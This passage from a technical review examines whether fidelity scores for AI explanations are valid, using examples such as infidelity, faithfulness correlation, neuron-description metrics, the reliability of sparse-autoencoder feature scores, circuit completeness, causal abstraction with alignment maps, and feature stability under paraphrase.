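The insertion ranking was much more stable. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly filled image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. They conclude that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly bring the network back to familiar images. If so, the insertion ranking is stable because it consistently measures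 the wrong thing.

A good baseline should remove information without making the image strange, and none of the existing ones did both. Filling the gap with realistic content can restore the information. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator that fills in the deleted background will paint more snow. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that brings activity in the second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off between the two goals than existing baselines, but that alone doesn't show that the resulting scores rank correct explanations above wrong ones.

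Researchers should state and justify the baseline, but the score shouldn't have to be independent of it. When Alice asks why she scored lower than the typical approved applicant, that applicant is the baseline and is part of her question. Justifying a baseline is difficult for photographs, because few users have a particular baseline image in mind.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

For a linear model with weights w₁, …, w_d, and independent random changes with mean zero and standard deviation s, infidelity reduces to

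infidelity = s² · [ (φ₁ − w₁)² + … + (φ_d − w_d)² ]

Alice's slopes (1, 1) get a perfect infidelity score of 0, and her contributions (−1, −1) get 8s². An explanation that attributes zero to both features gets 2s², which is a better score than her contributions get, even though her contributions are correct. A benchmark that applies infidelity both to methods that return slopes and to methods that return contributions will therefore rank them in a way that has little to do with their accuracy.

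Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, suits contributions better. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the correlation, over many sets of features, between the sum of a set's attributions and the change in output when the features in that set take baseline values.

Multiplying every attribution by ten does not change a correlation. Adding a constant to every attribution does not change it either, if the sets all have the same size. The attributions (3, 2, 1) and (−7, −8, −9) therefore get the same score, although every feature raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second. In effect, this score treats attributions as measurements on an interval scale, so it cannot detect a violation of additive completeness.

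### Tests with damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested six scores on their damaged explanations. They represented each explanation as one curve per feature, then either added noise to the curves or shuffled the values within each curve. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The test covered 13 datasets, four kinds of model and four explanation methods. The table shows how often the intact explanation did better than the damaged one on each score, where guessing would give 50%. Noise levels are relative to the variation in the curve.

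| Score | Noise, half as large | Noise, twice as large | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| R² of a predictor built from the explanation | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity, the two measures of concentration, score the damaged version better because noise inflates a few features at random. They are therefore not valid evidence of fidelity, but this is no reason to avoid using them to measure sparsity.

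Infidelity's better scores for shuffled curves are a more serious problem, since it is supposed to measure fidelity. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mostly depends on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves, and the formula above supports this. These curves show contributions, and if those are unrelated to the slopes, infidelity is lowest for small attributions, whether or not they are correct. A fairer test would convert the contributions to slopes first.

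Max-sensitivity does well on random damage, but it doesn't measure fidelity either. It measures how much the explanation can change under small changes to the input, so it detects random damage because that damage makes smooth curves jagged. Turning every curve upside down would reverse the explanation's meaning without changing the score, and a constant explanation would get a perfect score. Passing one kind of damage test is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, and good tests should include explanations that are smooth but wrong.

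Selbæk and Hammer also correlated their own score, the R² in the second row, with the five established ones. When they ranked the four explanation methods for the same model and data, the average rank correlation was 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity, but at most 0.04 with the other three, which measure sparsity or stability. Their score thus correlates moderately with other fidelity scores and hardly at all with measures of different properties, as convergent and discriminant validity require. But the correlation with infidelity is almost as high as with faithfulness correlation, even though infidelity failed the shuffling test, so a moderate correlation is weak evidence that a score is valid.

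Pooling all the datasets lowered the correlation with infidelity from 0.43 to 0.12, probably in part because infidelity depends on the units of the output and R² does not.

### Scores for descriptions of neurons

Researchers also write short descriptions of single neurons, such as "responds to pets", and score how well each description matches the inputs that activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 such scores. Their introductory example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

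| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Overlap, usually called intersection over union, divides the number of pictures that do both by the number that do at least one. If a neuron responds to pets, recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too general, and precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific.

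The two sanity checks generalise this. The missing labels test randomly removes about half of the correct description's labels. The extra labels test adds wrong labels until there are about twice as many. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.1% of its range for over 90% of neurons in each test. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real neurons in vision and language models and on simulated ideal neurons. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1-score, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

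Most failures occur because neurons respond rarely. Suppose a neuron responds to 5 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 5 and 5 others. The description's accuracy is 99.95%, almost the same as a perfect description's, but its overlap with the neuron's responses is only 0.5.

Sampling can also make an otherwise good score unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 work on neuron descriptions computed correlations on a sample that mixed the most activating inputs with random ones. With ordinary sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real neurons. This fell to 60% when half of the sample came from the most activating inputs, because so few of the sampled inputs could show that a description was too general.

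A second experiment used neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and tested whether correct descriptions scored above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, overlap 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did well even though it had failed a sanity check, perhaps because few of the incorrect descriptions were too specific in the way that precision fails to detect.

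Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, did worst, at 0.09. Most inputs barely activate a neuron, and their order is largely noise. Treating numbers as ordinal can therefore discard differences in size that matter, so it is not always the cautious choice.

### Do the scores repeat?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the reliability of such scores when language models do all the work. One model describes a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found, and another grades the description. They compared four scores. Simulation has the grader predict how strongly each word activates the feature, and detection has it pick out the passages that do. Fuzzing asks whether the marked words are the right ones, and purity whether strong activations occur only with the concept.

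For about 250 features per experiment, they changed one part of the procedure at a time and computed

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features comes from grading the same feature under different conditions. They count values above 0.75 as good and below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and then for the larger Apertus-8B:

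| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random choice of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

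The second row is the most damaging, because a feature's score should not depend on which texts are randomly drawn from the same source. Yet a feature's simulation score on one sample did not predict its score on another. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Disagreement between sources is harder to interpret, because a feature may really respond to computer code and not to encyclopaedia articles. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

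Averaging over several random choices helps if the reliability is above zero. Averaging m measurements raises a reliability of r to mr/(1 + (m − 1)r), by a standard formula. Detection would need 14 choices of texts on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75. For simulation and purity, r is about zero, so averaging would not help.

The paper's warning about comparing sparse autoencoder designs is partly too strong. It rests on the observation that the procedure causes more variance than the design. On Pythia, the random choice of texts alone accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. But researchers compare designs by their average over many features, and independent errors largely cancel in an average. The largest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations. With 250 features each, the standard error of such a gap is about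 0.09, so chance in individual grades is unlikely to explain it. However, averaging does not remove errors that shift all the features' scores together. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the source of the texts, and the two designs that differed by 0.44 on simulation differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

Detection was the most reliable score overall, but its validity is doubtful. It compares the most activating passages with random ones, using the area under the ROC curve. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this statistic often fails to detect that a description is too general. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs, the description is "animals", and 2% of random passages mention an animal. The description fits every activating passage and only 2% of the random ones, so it gets a nearly perfect score.

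### Justified requirements

These findings support five modest requirements on a score that claims to measure fidelity, and common scores fail each of them in some uses:

| Requirement | Failures |
|---|---|
| The score specifies the changes whose effects the explanation should predict | Deletion and insertion without a stated baseline |
| On a model simple enough to check by hand, the correct explanation gets the best grade | Infidelity with random changes, if the explanation lists contributions |
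| Damaging a correct explanation worsens its grade | Sparseness and complexity, if used to judge fidelity; recall and precision for neurons |
| Repeating the measurement gives a similar grade | Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity for single features, with one random choice of texts |
| Conclusions use only comparisons that the scale supports | Averages of infidelity over models with different output units |

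Other common requirements are harder to justify. A fidelity score does not have to reward short explanations. It also does not have to agree with every other fidelity score, because some of them measure different things.

The five requirements are compatible, at least for linear models. One method that meets them starts with a baseline that suits the user's question. For every possible set of features, it resets the set to the baseline and compares the sum of the set's attributions with the actual fall in the output. The explanation's grade is the average of the squared differences. For a linear model, the correct contributions get exactly 0 and any other attribution gets more. The calculation uses no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same grade. The grades are in squared points of output, so they can be averaged over applicants to the same lender. If the model is continuous, the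 grade of a fixed explanation also changes smoothly with the input.

Interactions between features make the grades harder to interpret. For exclusive-or at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the best attribution is −1/3 for each bit, and its average squared error over the three non-empty sets is still 4/9. So a bad grade doesn't always mean a poor explanation. The same is true of Selbæk and Hammer's R². The grade also applies only to resetting features to the baseline, so Alice needs a different score if she wants to know what another $1,000 of income would do.

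## Do the same conflicts arise when explaining a network's internal parts?

Similar conflicts arise in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm a network runs and where in the network each step happens. This involves explaining how neurons work together, which a good description of one neuron doesn't do. People want these explanations to be faithful, short and stable too. Theorems and counterexamples prove that many incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests. The evidence is mostly experimental on how much is lost by keeping explanations short and on the effect of paraphrasing.

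### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that links the network's inputs to its outputs. Researchers test a circuit's fidelity by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the output stays the same. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measure fidelity with the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different outputs.

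Wang and colleagues, who traced a circuit in the language model GPT-2 in 2022, also required the circuit to be complete and minimal. Let F measure how well the network M or the circuit C performs the task.

- Completeness: for every set K of the circuit's parts, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is a set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's performance.

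Suppose two neurons, a and b, compute the same thing, and the network outputs the larger of the two. The circuit {a} reproduces the network's output exactly, but it is incomplete, because removing a breaks the circuit, while the full network still works using b. The circuit {a, b} is complete and minimal, because b matters once a is removed. Fidelity, completeness and minimality are therefore compatible in this example. But requiring the smallest faithful circuit conflicts with completeness and forces an arbitrary choice between a and b, much as naming a single reason for Alice's refusal did.

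Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h at some layer and rebuilds them from a few active features:

h ≈ W₂ · s(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂, and the function s leaves most features at zero. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input. An explanation in terms of these features describes the replacement network, so it applies to the model only if the two match.

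### Axioms for a step-by-step interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for explanations of a whole computation. They divide the network into steps and write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. For each step, an abstraction function translates the network's activations into the symbols that the program uses, and a concretisation function translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom must hold at every step i, for at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs:

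| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Running the program from the start through step i gives the symbols that one reads off the network after step i |
| Component equivalence | Running only step i of the program, on symbols read off the network just before, gives the symbols read off just after |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first i steps with the program's leaves the network's output unchanged |
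| Component replaceability | Replacing only step i leaves the network's output unchanged |

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of n steps fails component equivalence on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the whole program fails on at most a fraction nε. With 100 steps and an ε of 1%, that bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. For replaceability, even this weak bound needs extra assumptions, such as every step of the network being invertible.

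### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₃", and up to five variables. The network must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. It was right 99.76% of the time.

In this interpretation, the first block of the network parses the text into clauses. In the second block, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

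They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that keep a neuron inactive. The table gives their upper 95% confidence limits for ε, so even a perfect match on the test formulas appears as 0.004%.

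| Test | Lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The parsed clauses match, ignoring the order within a clause | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| The predicted activity of all 34 neurons matches | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The program's final answer matches the network's | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simpler description is less faithful to the neurons but more faithful to the output. Its lists together cover all 32 possible assignments, so the program solves every puzzle correctly and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. It would agree just as well with any equally accurate network, whatever its mechanism. The decision trees miss two of the 32 assignments, so they reject some satisfiable formulas. Agreement on outputs is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, and only the equivalence axioms can be used to detect that the simpler description is less faithful to the neurons. This example shows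 a trade-off in one small network and doesn't prove that it holds in general.

In another test, they corrupted the interpretation by replacing 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones. Component equivalence for the neurons didn't change, because that test starts from the network's own clauses. Prefix equivalence detected the damage, with ε rising from 18.2% to 21.2%. For the final answer, ε rose only from 1.28% to 3.15%, although about one formula in ten now contained a wrong clause. The last step needs only one active neuron, so many earlier mistakes don't change the answer.

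The results also depend on the translation functions. The researchers count a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when translating back. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons would have changed 13.5% of the network's answers for the lists and 24.9% for the decision trees.

An older interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 shows the same dependence. It satisfies the axioms almost perfectly if two internal states count as equal whenever they have the same effect on everything that follows. If the states must instead agree after rounding to one decimal place, the middle step fails on every input. A small ε therefore means little unless one also knows how much freedom the translation had.

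### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Causal abstraction tests whether an algorithm describes what a network computes. The experimenter runs the algorithm on two inputs, replaces an intermediate value in the first run with the value from the second, and records the new output. Making the corresponding swap in the network should give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

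A network rarely stores an intermediate value in a single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then convert the result back. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximize the accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm that solves the task then matches any network that solves it, under these conditions:

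- One could list all possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The lender's model shows how the proof works. Suppose all amounts are whole dollars and the hidden activations are income and savings. An absurd algorithm first stores whether the income is even. It then gives the lender's usual decision if the stored value is correct and the opposite decision if it isn't. In normal use the stored value is always correct, so the algorithm always gives the usual decision. But if the stored value for someone with an even income is replaced with the value from someone with an odd income, the decision is reversed.

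The lender's model doesn't work this way, but an alignment map can make it pass. Suppose the applicants are numbered, and the map sends applicant n's activations to (1, n) if the income is even and (0, n) if it is odd. For an applicant with an even income, the swap can produce (0, n), which belongs to no real applicant. The map can translate this pair back into any unused activations, such as an income and savings that include half a dollar, chosen to give the opposite decision. The model then behaves exactly like the absurd algorithm under every swap, but only because of the map, which is a lookup table.

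This proves that such a map exists, but leaves open whether training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained neural networks as maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" with the right name. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, accuracy on the swaps was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. In a second task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, accuracy exceeded 80% for untrained networks.

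Other results were less extreme. In the equality task, no map reached much more than 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, so a map that exists in theory can be hard to learn. In the sentence task, maps trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names, apparently because they had learned facts about the training names instead of a general mechanism.

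### Are linear maps enough?

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which should be enough to find a network's features if it stores them as directions in the space of activations. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, but they could not formally justify the choice.

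Palumbo and colleagues make a similar point about their own axioms. Suppose one interpretation is that a part of the network stores x, and another is that it stores 1/x. If the translation functions can compute reciprocals, both can satisfy all four axioms. If the functions must be linear, the axioms can distinguish them.

However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that even invertible linear maps can find a feature that the network doesn't use. For example, a language model might have two relevant activations, g and v. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is "man" and +1 if it is "woman". The second, v, controls the verb. The model writes "are" if v is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so v = −1 in both cases, and g has no effect on the verb.

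The linear map (g, v) → (g + v, g) turns "man" into (−2, −1) and "woman" into (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman" gives (0, −1), which translates back to g = −1 and v = 1, so the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is singular or plural, but this effect comes from the map, which reads one direction and writes to another that the model never connects to it. Rotations, a narrower class of linear maps, are less prone to this. A rotation that mixes the two activations equally would raise v only to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". But the paper proves a version of the theorem for rotations too, under stricter conditions.

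The researchers found such maps in real models. One was for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The supposed feature was whether the last digits add up to more than 9, requiring a carry. Rotations alone had failed to find it, but a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates succeeded, and swaps then changed the answer by 10, as they should. Yet removing those two dimensions only reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the feature was spurious. But a map of the same kind could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

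Restricting the map is therefore necessary but not sufficient. High accuracy on swaps is more convincing if the map also works on new kinds of input and removing the feature damages the behaviour it supposedly explains.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Méloux and colleagues show that many explanations can fit the same model, even with much simpler maps and very small networks. This differs from the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then searched for explanations in two ways.

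They first looked for circuits, then tried to interpret each one. They found 85 circuits with no error. On average, there were 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons with logic gates such as AND and OR that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They then reversed the order, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for neurons that could implement each one's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

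Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

One such network is enough to prove that these tests do not guarantee a unique explanation. It is less clear how serious the problem is for large models. Exclusive-or has only four distinct inputs, so a circuit can easily match it. When the researchers trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but levelled off after four functions. But they also found 3,209 error-free circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

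Many of these explanations conflict only if we treat each as the one true mechanism. In the example with duplicate neurons, "a is enough" and "b is enough" are both true. Either may satisfy somebody who wants to predict or control the network, but somebody who wants to know what happens when a fails needs the complete circuit. Requiring completeness would therefore probably rule out some of the 85.

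### Do features survive a paraphrase?

For replacement networks, input stability means that a sentence and its paraphrase should activate much the same features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small language models, using sparse autoencoders for all five and transcoders for four. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. They measured overlap as intersection over union, so sharing half of the 20 gives an overlap of 0.33. The table shows the lowest and highest results, averaged over layers, among the nine replacement networks:

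| Change to the sentence | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| All earlier content words replaced by synonyms | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Whole sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The overlaps were lowest for GPT-2's autoencoder and highest for its transcoder. In Gemma 2, the autoencoder had higher overlaps than the transcoder, so neither type is more stable in general. These figures come from the most disruptive paraphrases the researchers found, and typical paraphrases may reduce the overlap less.

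Some of these changes may be correct, because a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. A dictionary synonym can alter a sentence's meaning, and GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

Fidelity and stability can even be strictly incompatible. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs every activation to within δ, both before and after a paraphrase. If every feature kept exactly the same strength, the two reconstructions would be identical, so the true activations could differ by at most 2δ. If a paraphrase moves an activation further than that, at least one feature's strength must change. The same features could still be active, however, so this argument doesn't explain the low overlaps.

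### The certified gap

Ladner and Althoff also computed guaranteed upper bounds on δ. For each sentence, they considered a continuous region of activations that includes those of its paraphrases. A verification program then proved a bound, valid throughout that region, on the difference between the replacement network's output and the activations it is supposed to match.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, this bound was below 1. But the paraphrases moved the model's activations by similar amounts, so an error within the bound could still hide the whole effect of a paraphrase. The gap was larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders, which have to approximate a computation instead of reproducing their input. The largest errors the researchers actually found also grew in later layers, so the increase is not due only to weakness in the verification program.

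Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that takes the whole region into account reduced the certified bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9, so the autoencoder became both sparser and, as measured by the bound, closer to the model.

This seems to contradict the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. That trade-off is provable only in the limited sense that, for a fixed set of features, allowing one more to be active can never raise the lowest achievable error, because one could leave the extra feature at zero. For example, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the activation (1, 1) together, but neither can do so alone. Adding a third feature, (1, 1), removes the conflict for this activation. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every training example could reconstruct each example exactly with one active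 feature, but it would only have memorised them.

Retraining changes the features themselves, and the original autoencoder may not have been the best possible for its level of sparsity. It was also trained to reduce the average error on ordinary inputs, not the largest error in a region around them. A reduction in the largest error doesn't show that the average error improved as much. How much accuracy a sparser replacement network has to lose in a large language model remains an empirical question.

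Even after retraining, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this mainly to the model's own lack of robustness. The 21% of predictions that changed give that explanation some support, but the other 79% stayed the same. The guarantee is also very strict because it covers activations that may not correspond to any real sentence. And some of the top 20 features were probably inactive to begin with, since only 14 features were active on average. The number that stay in the top 20 under every real paraphrase could therefore be well above three, but nobody has proved that it is.
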